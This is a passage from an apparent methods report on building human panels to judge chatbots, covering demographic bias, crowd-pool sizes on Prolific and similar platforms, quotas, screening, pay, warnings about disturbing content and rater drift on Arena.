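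Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Who and What?*, which analyses ratings of hateful and offensive language using both the raters' traits and hundreds of features of the texts. In the two datasets they compared in full, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself. Earlier researchers had found demographic differences in one of these datasets, and Maurer and colleagues think the differences may have vanished because their model adjusts for each person's general strictness. Without that adjustment, a model would treat 50 ratings from one harsh 60-year-old as 50 separate pieces of evidence that 60-year-olds are harsh.

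But some traits did matter in combination with the content. In the offensiveness data, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. The patterns varied a lot between datasets. The statistical method also pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it would miss a modest difference that could still shift a panel's average by a point or two.

In other studies too, the usual demographic traits leave most of the variation unexplained. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. For judgements of sexism in tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation to the tweets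 themselves and the remaining 8% to demographics and random error combined. The same analysis nevertheless found that annotators from Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of others of labelling a tweet sexist. If other annotators were evenly split on a tweet, only about 6% of the African annotators would call it sexist.

### How both can be true

Demographics can explain little of the variation in individuals' answers and still skew a panel's verdict, because the error in the verdict depends on group averages. Suppose that half the population belongs to group A, of whom 60% accept a chatbot's answers, and half belongs to group B, of whom 50% do. For two groups of equal size, membership explains (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)² / 4*p*(1 − *p*) of the variation, where *p* is the overall acceptance rate. Here that is about 1%, so knowing someone's group is nearly useless for guessing their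 answer. But if group A fills 80% of the panel, the result will be 58% instead of 55%, which is 3 points too high.

Individual quirks mostly cancel out in a large panel, because one person's unusual strictness offsets another's leniency, but a surplus of people from group A doesn't cancel out. Even for the lynching conversation, race would explain only about 12% of the variation in answers in a population split equally between people who judged like the Black panellists and people who judged like the White ones.

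Averages over many items can also hide large differences on a few. If two groups agree on 340 conversations and differ by 34 points on the other ten, the average difference is about 1 point. An organiser can ignore this disagreement when estimating the overall share of acceptable replies, but not when deciding whether to release a chatbot that produces the replies in those ten conversations.

Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out. Maurer and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and others in which more conservative raters found anti-Black posts less toxic than other people did, but found posts in African American English more toxic. Averaging over both kinds of post could make politics look irrelevant.

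So the evidence suggests that a panel's demographics matter, though not that every panel must mirror the population on every trait. When a verdict is an average over hundreds of ordinary items, a moderately lopsided panel will often be wrong by only a few points. The risk of a wrong verdict is much greater when the result is close, when the panel is very lopsided, or when the items concern a subject one group has particular reason to care about.

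### Using a pilot to choose the quotas

A panel of 1,000 is too small to match the population on every trait at once. Three age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education already make 120 combinations, many of which would be nearly empty. Adding politics, income and experience with chatbots would multiply the combinations further. Organisers would do better to find out which traits affect the judgement being asked for and set quotas on those.

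Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest recruiting in two stages. First, in a pilot, a broad mix of people all judge the same items so that the organiser can compare groups. The organiser then recruits the main panel with quotas on the traits that made a difference to the judgments. The pilot should include some items that are likely to divide people, since ordinary ones may show no differences. It should also ask about relevant experience as well as the standard demographics. For medical chatbots, it might ask whether people have a chronic illness or care for a relative.

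The organiser can then multiply each difference by the imbalance the pool is likely to produce. Suppose that in the regulator's pilot, people aged 55 or over accept the answers 18 percentage points less often than younger people, and women accept them 2 points less often than men. Without quotas, the panel would be 15% older people instead of 38%, and 56% women instead of 51%. The shortage of older people would make the acceptance rate about 4 points too high, while the surplus of women would make it only 0.1 points too low. An age quota is therefore worth having, but a gender quota would barely change the average. The organiser should also repeat the comparison for each important item, because differences on individual items can cancel out in the average.

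If the platform offers matching on age, sex and ethnicity at little extra cost, the organiser may as well use it whatever the pilot shows. The pilot is then most useful for finding whether other traits, such as education or experience of discrimination, affect the verdict.

The most common weakness of pilots is that they have too few participants. With 100 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points for a single item on which opinion is evenly split. With 400 in each, it is still about 7. If a pilot finds "no significant difference" between small groups, it may therefore have missed one large enough to change the verdict. Differences between combinations of traits are even harder to detect because the groups are smaller, such as the nine White men and nine Asian women in the DICES data.

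A study can also make the opposite mistake and find differences that aren't there. Testing ten traits on 40 items takes 400 comparisons, and about 20 of them would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none of the traits mattered. A surprising difference is worth checking on new people before using it to set a recruitment quota.

A pilot also shows only how people judge the items in it. If none of the test conversations mentions pregnancy, the organiser won't learn whether women and men judge advice about it differently. The next version of the chatbot may give replies that divide people in new ways, so the organiser has to repeat the pilot when the product or the question changes substantially.

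Finally, a pilot drawn from the same pool as the main panel misses the same kinds of people. If the pool attracts only 70-year-olds who are comfortable with technology, the pilot may find no difference by age, and an age quota would only recruit more 70-year-olds like them. To detect this, the organiser needs some judgements from outside the pool, such as from a probability panel.

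## Who is in the crowd pools and who is missing

Even when an organiser knows which traits matter, people who have them can be hard to find, because crowd pools are smaller than their headline numbers and different pools tend to be short of the same kinds of people.

### How many people a pool can reach

A platform can count everyone who ever signed up, everyone recently active, or everyone available now, and these numbers can differ greatly. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated that Mechanical Turk had more than 100,000 workers, about 2,000 of whom were active at any given time.

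Researchers estimated the size of the pool by running the same survey many times and counting how often the same people came back, which is how ecologists count fish. If one survey reaches *n*<sub>1</sub> workers, a second reaches *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* workers appear in both, the pool contains roughly *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m* people. For example, if two surveys each reached 1,000 workers and 100 workers took both, the estimate would be 10,000.

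The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to take a survey, which isn't true of crowd workers. Suppose a pool has 2,000 regulars, who each have a 30% chance of taking any given survey, and 98,000 occasional workers, who each have a 0.4% chance. Two surveys would each draw about 990 people, with about 180 taking both, so the formula would put the pool at about 5,400 people instead of 100,000. Difallah and colleagues therefore allowed for some workers being far more active than others. The low estimate is still useful to a requester because it reflects how heavily surveys draw on the regulars, who are 2% of the pool in this example but about 60% of each panel.

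Osbourne (2026), in *What's New*, reported that Prolific had more than 330,000 participants who had been active in the past 90 days, up from the "200k+" it advertised in early 2025. Some of the increase may come from a change in what counts as active. Prolific's new filter for recent activity includes anyone who has logged in or looked at their dashboard, even if they haven't done a study.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the active pool at 101,954 workers in the US, 53,504 in the UK and 12,785 in Canada. That is about one adult in 1,000 in the UK and one in 2,600 in the US and Canada. If members of a group that makes up 1% of adults joined at the average rate, the pool would include about 1,000 of them in the US and 500 in the UK, and only some of those would see a study in time.

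The time of day a survey launches also affects who takes part. Sehgal and colleagues launched a survey of 2,500 people in all three countries, without quotas, during the UK morning, when most of North America was asleep. The UK supplied 71% of the participants, although it has only 32% of the three countries' active workers. The simplest fix is to run a separate study for each country.

A large panel can need more people from a small demographic group than the crowd pool can supply. For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), researchers ordered a US sample of 5,000 from Prolific, to be matched on age, gender and ethnicity. More than a fifth of US adults are 65 or over, so the sample needed about 1,100 of them. Prolific couldn't find enough, and the panel had too many people aged 25–44. The paper still describes the panel as representative. A panel of 500 would have needed only about 110 people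 in the oldest group, so a smaller sample may match the population better than a large one.

Specialists are even scarcer. Osbourne lists more than 700 verified doctors on Prolific but only about 45 pharmacists, so the regulator with the medication chatbot could not run a large panel of pharmacists there.

CloudResearch Connect, a rival platform, accepted only US adults when Hartman, Moss and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Introducing Connect by CloudResearch*. Researchers could match a sample to the census at no extra charge. CloudResearch says Connect is far smaller than its Prime Panels marketplace, which draws on other companies' panels, so an organiser who needs people from a small group should check how many are available before designing the study.

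### How the panels compare with the public

Most published figures describe panels that researchers drew from a pool, often with quotas, rather than the pool itself. Sehgal and colleagues' survey is useful because it had no quotas. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, compares a UK Prolific panel of 616 people with census and election figures. For the US, *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) describes 651 people recruited through Prolific with targets for age, gender and ethnicity. The Mechanical Turk figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of the platform's American workers and are now out of date.

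| Trait | Panel | Share of panel | Share of population | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | Prolific US, UK and Canada, no quotas, 2026 | 17% | About 39% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Aged 55 or over | Prolific UK, quotas, 2026 | 38% | 39% | *The AI's Poker Face* |
| Women | Prolific UK, quotas, 2026 | 52% | 51% | *The AI's Poker Face* |
| White | Prolific UK, quotas, 2026 | 81% | 82% | *The AI's Poker Face* |
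| Asian | Prolific UK, quotas, 2026 | 6.5% | 9.3% | *The AI's Poker Face* |
| Black | Prolific UK, quotas, 2026 | 7.6% | 4.0% | *The AI's Poker Face* |
| Labour | Prolific UK, quotas, 2026 | 49% | 35% of 2024 votes | *The AI's Poker Face* |
| Conservative | Prolific UK, quotas, 2026 | 19% | 23% of 2024 votes | *The AI's Poker Face* |
| Hispanic | Prolific US, quotas, 2025 | 6.5% | About 17% | *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* |
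| Bachelor's degree or higher | Prolific US, quotas, 2025 | 58–67% | Under 40% | *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | Mechanical Turk US, 2016 | 51% | 36% of working adults | Pew Research Center |
| Aged 49 or under | Mechanical Turk US, 2016 | 88% | 66% of working adults | Pew Research Center |
| Household income up to $75,000 | Mechanical Turk US, 2016 | 74% | 47% of working adults | Pew Research Center |

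Quotas work for the traits they cover. People aged 55 or over made up 17% of a Prolific panel recruited without quotas, less than half their share of the population. The British panel, which used quotas, matched the country's adults to within about a percentage point in every age band. *The AI's Poker Face* compares that panel with census percentages that include children in the total, which makes all five adult age bands look over-represented. The table above uses shares of the adult population instead.

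Panels can stay badly skewed on traits that have no quotas. Nearly half of the British panel supported Labour, which won about 35% of the vote in 2024. Party affiliation is not quite the same as a vote, but the difference is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 15 points. The American panel had far too many graduates, although the exact excess is unclear because the published education figures add up to 109%.

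The shortage of Hispanic people is partly due to how the researchers counted. The American study listed "Hispanic" alongside "White", "Black" and "Multiracial", and each participant appears in only one category. The census records Hispanic origin separately from race, so a Hispanic person who also identifies as White counts as Hispanic there but may not have in the study. But other panels have similar gaps. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), only 3.4% of 83 Prolific participants were Hispanic, though with so few people that could be partly chance.

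*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compares samples totalling 13,053 people. Those with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, even in their attitudes, but their members often answered less carefully or honestly. An organiser may therefore have to choose between a more representative pool and better answers.

### What census categories miss

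Someone can fit a quota and still be unusual for their age, sex and ethnicity. Pew Research Center (2016) put the same 56 questions to nine opt-in samples from eight suppliers, and found that such samples included too many politically and civically engaged people. People who like giving their opinions are more likely to join a survey site, and they may also have firmer views than their neighbours about how companies should run a chatbot.

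Interest in AI is a more direct problem for panels that judge it. In a follow-up of 500 people from Sehgal and colleagues' survey, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32% at least daily. A regulator who recruited this way could easily get too few people who avoid chatbots.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams that each received $100,000 from the company to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Some teams found that the people they recruited online also tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behaved in general. OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the bias is unknown, but the company had little to gain from reporting that panels may judge its products too favorably.

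Most of the teams also struggled to recruit people with little internet access or experience. Even people who took part could have their opinions recorded inaccurately. The team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, ran discussion groups in person as well as online, but found that speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other Philippine languages poorly.

Pay and spare time also affect who signs up. According to Hartman and colleagues, participants on Connect earned $9–10 an hour on average in 2023, and most saw surveys as paid leisure. That appeals more to someone with free afternoons and a small income than to a surgeon or a parent with two jobs. On Mechanical Turk, workers were better educated than other working Americans but more likely to live in households earning $75,000 or less. A quota on education would not have brought in richer people and might have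 made the panel poorer.

Disabled people could be over- or under-represented in crowd panels. Working from home suits some people whose health makes an ordinary job difficult, and Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, cite a 2013 study that considered Mechanical Turk potentially useful for research on psychiatric disorders. But a survey page that doesn't work with a screen reader shuts out blind panellists, even if the pool includes many of them. Organisers can check for such barriers before launch by asking a few disabled people to try the task.

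### Pools in other countries

Posch and colleagues surveyed workers in ten countries on CrowdFlower, a platform later called Figure Eight and then Appen. They asked for 900 responses per country in 2016 and again eight months later, and kept almost 12,000 after removing careless ones. Workers' demographics and dependence on the income differed greatly between countries, but the make-up of each country's workforce was mostly stable over the eight months. The make-up of a "global" panel with no country quotas could therefore change just because its workers came from a different mix of countries.

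The mix of nationalities also depended heavily on the platform. Americans and Indians made up over 80% of Mechanical Turk's workers, but Posch and colleagues cite an earlier survey of CrowdFlower in which only 2.8% of workers were American and 8.5% Indian. When their own data collection began, Venezuela was CrowdFlower's most active country, with 18.5% of its traffic. They think payment methods explain much of the difference between the platforms. For years, Mechanical Turk paid workers in the US and India in money but most others in Amazon gift cards, whereas CrowdFlower's partner sites offered more ways to get paid.

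Company workforces have similar gaps. Google's 2022 paper on LaMDA, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT, includes tables of its raters' demographics and acknowledges that people aged 25–34 were over-represented. Publishing such tables is good practice because readers can't otherwise judge who is missing from a vendor's workforce.

Most participants on Prolific live in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. The platform also has small numbers of people in countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya, but its list of countries doesn't include China, Pakistan, Bangladesh or Nigeria. Prolific therefore can't be the only source for a panel meant to represent the world's adults.

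The list of countries also changes. *SCOOTER* (2025), in which people judged altered images, recruited many South Africans and few citizens of Asian countries through Prolific. South Africa is no longer on the list, so anyone who repeats the study with the same settings will get a different panel.

### Volunteers

Nobody recruits the voters on Arena, so the organisers can't set quotas for them. As *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, its data depend on people choosing to use the site and then choosing to vote. The data therefore omit the judgement of someone who reads both answers and closes the page without voting.

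Arena's public log for 2023 and 2024 has no field for voters' age, sex or education, so analysts can't weight the votes to match a population. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the log recorded details of each vote including the time, the language of the prompt and an identifier based on the voter's network address. The identifier is an imperfect record of individuals because people in an office may share one address and one person may use several.

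The French government runs its own version of Arena. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 from unpaid voters who needed no account. About 89% of its data is in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in one large dataset from Arena's early years. But its voters still lean towards people interested in AI or digital tools, so they are not a cross-section of France.

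Outreach can also change who votes. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and Termignon and colleagues think this may be why science and education make up almost a third of its topics. Pix, a French platform for teaching digital skills, has added the site to its AI course and expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. If even a small fraction of them vote, the leaderboard could shift towards students' preferences even if the models stayed the same.

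### The 2021 influx to Prolific

A paid pool can change just as suddenly. In late July 2021, a teenager posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn extra money, and it got more than four million views. *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021) reports that about 30,000 people signed up as a result, with a strong skew towards women in their twenties.

One researcher who had set no unusual restrictions found that 91% of respondents to a survey were female and 7% were male. Futurism reports that women's share of responses across Prolific rose from about 50% to 75%, then fell to around 60%. It also quotes a member of a Stanford laboratory who saw the American pool double from 40,000 to 80,000. That increase of 40,000 is more than the 30,000 sign-ups Prolific reported, so the two figures probably measure different things.

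Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021) reports Prolific's estimate that the influx disrupted about a third of the studies active at the time, though Prolific thought most could be salvaged. A researcher who had asked for participants' sex could recruit more men or adjust the results. Without either correction, going from 50% women to 91% would have moved the result by about 10 percentage points if women and men disagreed about the question as much as they did about the image searches in Kingsley and colleagues' study.

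Until then, Prolific had not actively balanced studies by demographics, but researchers could set their own filters. Afterwards, it credited researchers with its fees for studies in which fewer than 25% of participants were male. It also made its representative samples free for a while and added a temporary filter for the date participants joined.

Researchers can now set quotas within a study, but the default settings carry the same risk. Prolific still warns in *How do I choose who takes my study?* that it can't guarantee the demographics of a study without filters. An organiser can catch a sudden shift by releasing places in batches and checking the age and sex of the participants in each batch before releasing the next. Comparing the whole panel with earlier ones would also reveal a change, but only after the organiser has paid for the whole panel.

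### Using the same people repeatedly

Filtering out newcomers leaves a panel of people with more practice at surveys, as Charalambides acknowledged when introducing the join-date filter. The 408 workers whose records Sehgal and colleagues analysed had made 712,930 submissions to Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of about 1,750 each, counting studies they gave up or didn't qualify for. These workers were not typical, since the researchers had chosen experienced people who used ChatGPT every week. But people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were also under-represented in the survey of 2,500, which had no experience requirement.

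Repeat participation makes separate studies less independent than they look. Two panels of 1,000 drawn at random from a pool of 100,000 will have about ten people in common, but about 200 if the pool is only 5,000 regulars. An organiser who repeats a study and gets the same verdict may be getting it partly from the same people.

Taking part in many studies can also change how people answer. Prolific cites research from 2015 showing that effects could be smaller among people who had seen an experiment before, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Someone who has judged hundreds of chatbots may recognise a standard safety question and know which answers researchers consider bad. They may also spot errors that a beginner would miss, so an experienced panel is useful for finding faults, but it may not show how a first-time user would react.

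Judges can also become stricter over time. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only comparisons between models that had not changed, and measured how often voters chose "both are bad" instead of picking a winner or declaring a tie. For the same pair of models, this share rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

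The same voters became stricter by 1.9 points a month, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain the change. Practice on the site can't fully explain it either, because people who first voted later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rose as AI improved generally. They found the same pattern after adjusting for the language, difficulty and subject of the prompts, but the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves, so what people asked may have changed in subtler ways.

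Voters' preferences between models were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A panel that compares two chatbots may therefore rank them much the same a year later, but a panel that rates each chatbot as acceptable or unacceptable may fail one it would have passed earlier.

Organisers can check whether judges' standards have risen by including some of the same old answers in every round. If approval of those answers falls by 5 points, the judges have probably become stricter, and the same fall for the new chatbot is no evidence that it got worse. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by using votes on other models to correct each model's results, which reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Replacing the panel wouldn't solve the problem, since the new panellists would have higher standards too.

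New participants are still useful when the panel is meant to represent ordinary users. Prolific used to balance new and experienced participants automatically, but Prolific's *Which participants will take my study?* says it has disabled that system. Organisers can limit participants' previous submissions themselves, but the limit only counts studies on Prolific. After Mechanical Turk's closure, someone with three submissions on Prolific may have spent ten years answering surveys elsewhere.

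## Recruiting the panel: screening, quotas and pay

Suppose the regulator with the medication chatbot wants a panel of 100 Black Americans aged 55 or over who take heart medication. The US pool that Sehgal and colleagues measured has 101,954 active workers. In this invented example, 15% of them are 55 or over, 8% are Black and 10% take heart medication. If the three traits are independent, about 122 workers have all three (101,954 × 0.15 × 0.08 × 0.10). If 30% of them take part, the regulator gets 37 panellists, 63 too few.

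The regulator could pay more or wait longer, but it would need 82% of the eligible people to take part. The traits probably aren't independent, since older people are more likely to take heart medication. If a quarter of the older Black workers take it, about 306 people qualify and 92 take part, which is still too few. Looking up the number of people with the combination is safer than multiplying percentages. Prolific shows researchers a live count of participants who match their filters, though it hides exact counts below five. When the count is too low, the regulator can accept fewer panellists, drop a requirement or recruit somewhere else.

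### Eligibility rules

The live count also shows who each eligibility rule excludes. The organiser can record the count before and after adding a rule, both for the whole pool and for each group that matters. A rule that removes 20% of younger people and 50% of older people will make the panel younger, even if the rule isn't about age.

A minimum approval rate of 98% is an imperfect test of diligence, partly because it is much harder to meet with a short record. Someone with one rejection needs 49 approvals to reach 98%, while someone with 1,000 submissions can have 20 rejections. Rejections also aren't always the worker's fault. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowd workers had done work that a requester rejected or didn't pay for, and they report that unclear instructions are often the cause. If earlier requesters rejected people for giving unusual answers, the filter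 also removes some of the people most likely to disagree with the majority. Adding a minimum number of past tasks leaves mostly experienced people whose work has rarely been rejected.

A desktop-only rule removes people who rely on their phones to go online. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) cites Pew figures from 2019 showing that 25% of Hispanic and 23% of Black households in the US relied on smartphones for internet access, compared with 12% of White households. The figure was 32% among adults who hadn't finished high school. Organisers can avoid most of this loss by making the task work on a small screen.

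Requiring people to read English well is reasonable if the chatbot answers in English, but then the panel can't show how well the product serves people who need a translation. Prolific requires everyone in its representative samples to be fluent in the country's language, so its US sample leaves out adults who read only Spanish.

### Profile data or a fresh screener

Filtering on members' existing profile answers costs nothing extra, and because members gave those answers before the study existed, they had no reason to tailor them to it. But profiles go out of date, and few platforms ask about something as specific as heart medication. CloudResearch will add a question on request and expects to have several qualified participants within about a week.

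The alternative is a fresh screener, a question at the start of the study that sends ineligible people away. Prolific's *Finding the right participants* explains that the researcher sets a maximum number of screen-outs, and that the study pauses when it reaches the limit. The researcher must pay each person sent away at least £0.10 or $0.14. To find 100 people with a trait that 5% of the pool has, a researcher would screen about 2,000 people and pay 1,900 of them only for the screener, at a cost of at least $266 before fees.

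False claims are also a problem when screening for rare traits. If 1% of a pool has a trait and 2% of the others say they do, about two thirds of the people who pass the screener are ineligible. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* describes a Vanderbilt University team that recruited twins online and found that most of the pairs weren't twins. It helps to disguise the qualifying answer, for example by asking "Which of these medicines do you take?" instead of "Do you take heart medication?" The organiser should keep the screener answers of people it turns away, because without them it can't tell whether a rule was too strict.

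### Quotas and "representative samples"

An organiser can set quotas for each trait separately or jointly for combinations of traits. Suppose a panel has 100 places, half for women and half for men, and half for people under 55 and half for people 55 or over. A panel of 50 younger women and 50 older men would meet separate quotas. Joint quotas prevent this by reserving 25 places for each of the four combinations, or cells.

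Prolific's *How do I balance my sample within demographics?* describes a tool that sets joint quotas. By default it divides the places equally between the answers to each question, so organisers who want to match a population have to enter that population's percentages. The tool allows at most 75 cells, and researchers can't change the quotas after publishing the study. Five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 cells, so adding two levels of education would make 100 and exceed the limit.

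Several companies also sell ready-made quotas based on a national census. The table compares Prolific's representative sample with the equivalents from CloudResearch Connect and the survey marketplace Cint, which explains its version in *Census representative quotas*.

| Product | Traits it matches | Joint or separate quotas | What happens to places that don't fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific representative sample | Age, sex and ethnicity in the standard version; politics or region can replace ethnicity | Joint | After 48 hours, the researcher can open them to people of any age |
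| Connect census-matched sample | Age, gender, race and ethnicity | Separate in CloudResearch's example | The researcher can admit people who match two quotas out of three |
| Cint census quotas | Age, gender and region in Cint's example | Separate | Cint marks them in red beforehand but still tries to fill them |

CloudResearch says that its census-matched sample is not a "representative" sample. Prolific uses the term for samples of at least 300 people in the UK or US. Prolific's software gives every demographic cell one place and divides the rest according to each cell's share of the population. In a sample of 300, a cell with 0.2% of the population would proportionally get 0.6 of a person, but it gets one person, who represents the whole cell.

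Two of Prolific's published quota categories cause problems for an American panel. The oldest age band is 55 and over, so people aged 55 to 64 could fill every place meant for older adults. The ethnic groups follow British official statistics (White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other), so there is no quota for Hispanic people. Prolific also doesn't set quotas for education or income, though it plans to add education and socio-economic status.

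These gaps matter for judgements of AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares a Prolific sample's answers to a 2024 survey about AI with those of a sample that the polling company Ipsos had also matched on education and income. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, but it was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI than the Ipsos sample. Other suppliers can apply an education quota. Pew Research Center (2023) used one for all three opt-in samples in its comparison of online surveys, along with quotas for race and ethnicity and for age by gender.

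Prolific says most of its representative samples are at least 90% full within 48 hours. The researcher can then keep waiting or loosen the requirements on the remaining places, but loosening them cannot be undone. If two places for Asian women in one age band are empty, for example, loosening the requirements opens them to Asian women of any age. The software may also move places to another sex or ethnic group to keep the overall balance on those two traits.

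Prolific then scores the result by the share of requirements that the participants met. In its example, 900 of 1,000 people match on all three traits, 80 match on two and 20 match on one, for an accuracy of 96%. A panel can score this high and still have far too few people from one group. Suppose the regulator needs 380 people aged 55 or over in a panel of 1,000, but 100 of those places go to younger people of the right sex and ethnicity. The accuracy is 96.7%, yet the share of older people has fallen from 38% to 28%. If older people accept the chatbot's answers 18 percentage points less often, as in the regulator's pilot, the panel's acceptance rate will be 1.8 points too high. Organisers should download the participants' demographic data and compare each group with its original quota rather than rely on the score.

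Prolific's help page on representative samples says researchers can add only two filters, one to block particular people and one to exclude participants from their earlier studies. But Prolific's *What is your pricing?* says existing filters can be combined with representative samples at no extra charge, so an organiser should check the study form before relying on either page. Screening non-users out of a sample of all adults won't produce a representative sample of chatbot users, because the remaining people will match neither population exactly.

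### Releasing places in stages

Besides checking the first batch for age and sex, the organiser can use it to fix problems with the task before paying for the whole panel. Fifty people are usually enough to show that a question is confusing or that a 10-minute task takes 18 minutes. Prolific locks the quotas and allows a higher base reward only when a study is underpaying, so some corrections require stopping the study and publishing a new version.

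Each person's start time is also worth keeping. If the first 200 panellists find 80% of the answers acceptable and the last 200 find only 70% acceptable, quick responders differ from slow ones, and those who never responded may differ even more. Such a gap is harder to interpret on survey marketplaces. Pew Research Center explains that they use routing software to send each respondent to the survey that needs them most, so who arrives depends partly on what other surveys are running that day.

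### Pay

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. Low pay deters people with better uses for their time. *Unlocking Insights into Prolific* (Aksoy and Nevo, 2025) reports an experiment on the platform in which the lowest wage people would accept was strongly correlated with their economic and social characteristics, so a study that pays little recruits a different panel from one that pays well. According to Prolific, this research suggests paying roughly $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 an hour for 30-minute studies, both above Prolific's own recommendation.

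Prolific charges companies a fee of 42.857% on top of rewards, and academics and non-profits 33.3%, so it earns more when researchers pay more. The cost of following the research is still modest. For a 15-minute task with 1,000 people, a company would pay about $2,860 at $8 an hour and $4,460 at $12.50, including the fee.

The reward is a fixed sum, so slow readers earn less per hour. If a $3 task is meant to take 15 minutes, someone who takes 25 earns $7.20 an hour instead of $12. According to Prolific's *Underpaying studies*, the platform calculates a study's hourly rate from the median completion time. It may therefore not flag a task that underpays blind people using screen readers or people reading in their second language. Comparing completion times between groups would reveal the problem. If many people open the study and leave, that might also be a sign of low pay, although they could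 have other reasons.

### Disturbing content

A panel that judges a chatbot's safety may have to read threats, racist abuse or instructions for self-harm. Some people will decline, and they may be the ones who would judge the material most harshly. Suppose 30% of the public would refuse to take part, and 80% of those refusers would call a set of replies harmful, compared with 50% of everyone else. Then 59% of the public would call the replies harmful, but only 50% of the panel would. Adjusting for age or ethnicity won't fix this unless willingness to read disturbing material is closely tied to those traits.

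Prolific requires researchers to warn participants about sensitive or disturbing content, under rules set out in *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?* The researcher picks a general label, adds keywords such as "graphic injuries" or "animal abuse", and gives a fuller description in the consent form. A filter limits the study to people who have said they are willing to see harmful, graphic or upsetting content. If a chatbot generates text during the study, the researcher has to label tasks by type and severity and let people skip any of them without penalty. People who change their minds after reading the warning can give up their place without harming their record.

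Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, interviewed 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three platform employees about how to warn workers of distressing content. Several designers feared that a detailed warning would put people off. Workers wanted the details so that they could decide for themselves, and some had met content much worse than they expected. One worker finished a distressing task because there was no way to skip the worst parts.

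The participants also disagreed about what counts as sensitive. One designer thought the word referred to workers' private information, while others had violence or bullying in mind. This is a good reason to name the content rather than rely on the word "sensitive". A platform employee suggested adding the odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of material. Pay was harder to agree on. One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour for this work, and four suggested $30 to $50, but a designer worried that higher pay would tempt people to take tasks that would upset them. Because the study had few participants, most of whom came through referrals, it is more useful for understanding these conflicts than for estimating how common each view is.

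There is some evidence that the designers' fear is exaggerated. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* describes an analysis by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet which found that trigger warnings made people no less likely to look at the material. The warnings made people more anxious beforehand and didn't reduce their distress afterwards. Paid workers can choose another task, so warnings may deter them more than they deter other people. A warning mainly helps people to refuse, and once they have started, it is the option to skip an item that protects them.

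The organiser can estimate how many people are missing by comparing the number of eligible people with and without the willingness filter, and by counting those who leave at the consent form. They could also recruit a few hundred people without the filter and ask them about a short, mild description of the content. If the unwilling people judge the description more strictly than the willing ones do, the main panel's verdict is probably too lenient.

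### Reminders and replacements

Reminders matter most when a study has several rounds. They bring back people who are busy or forgetful, and researchers can check whether those people judge differently by recording who answered before and after the reminder. On Prolific, participants can't join the next round until the researcher has approved their submission from the previous one, so a researcher who is slow to approve can lose people who wanted to continue. Each round must meet the minimum hourly rate on its own. The researcher can offer a bonus for completing every round, but should announce it at the start.

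When someone leaves a Prolific study with quotas or runs out of time, another person from the same demographic group can take their place. The finished panel then looks complete even if many people dropped out. Suppose 40 people aged 55 or over start a task, and 15 give up because the text is too small. Fifteen others in that age group, with better eyesight, then fill the quota. To see the dropouts, researchers would need more than the final panel's demographics, such as a record of everyone who started, with their age and the page they reached.

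### The Citizen Browser panel

Losses like these built up in Citizen Browser, a paid panel that the US news organisation The Markup created to record what Facebook showed its members. Facebook didn't publish how often people saw each post, so The Markup wanted to collect the data from users' own accounts. It originally planned to recruit a nationally representative panel of 1,200 people and to cover both Facebook and YouTube (Nieman Lab, 2020).

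By launch, the project covered only Facebook. A survey company invited a nationally representative sample of US adults. Those who joined answered questions about themselves, installed a desktop program and signed in to Facebook through it. They didn't have to do anything else. One to three times a day, the program loaded their home page, suggested groups and recommended pages and saved the results. Software removed names, photos and comments before anyone at The Markup could see the data, and an outside security firm checked the system. Because the program loaded the pages itself, it recorded what Facebook offered each account at that moment, whether or not the member was looking.

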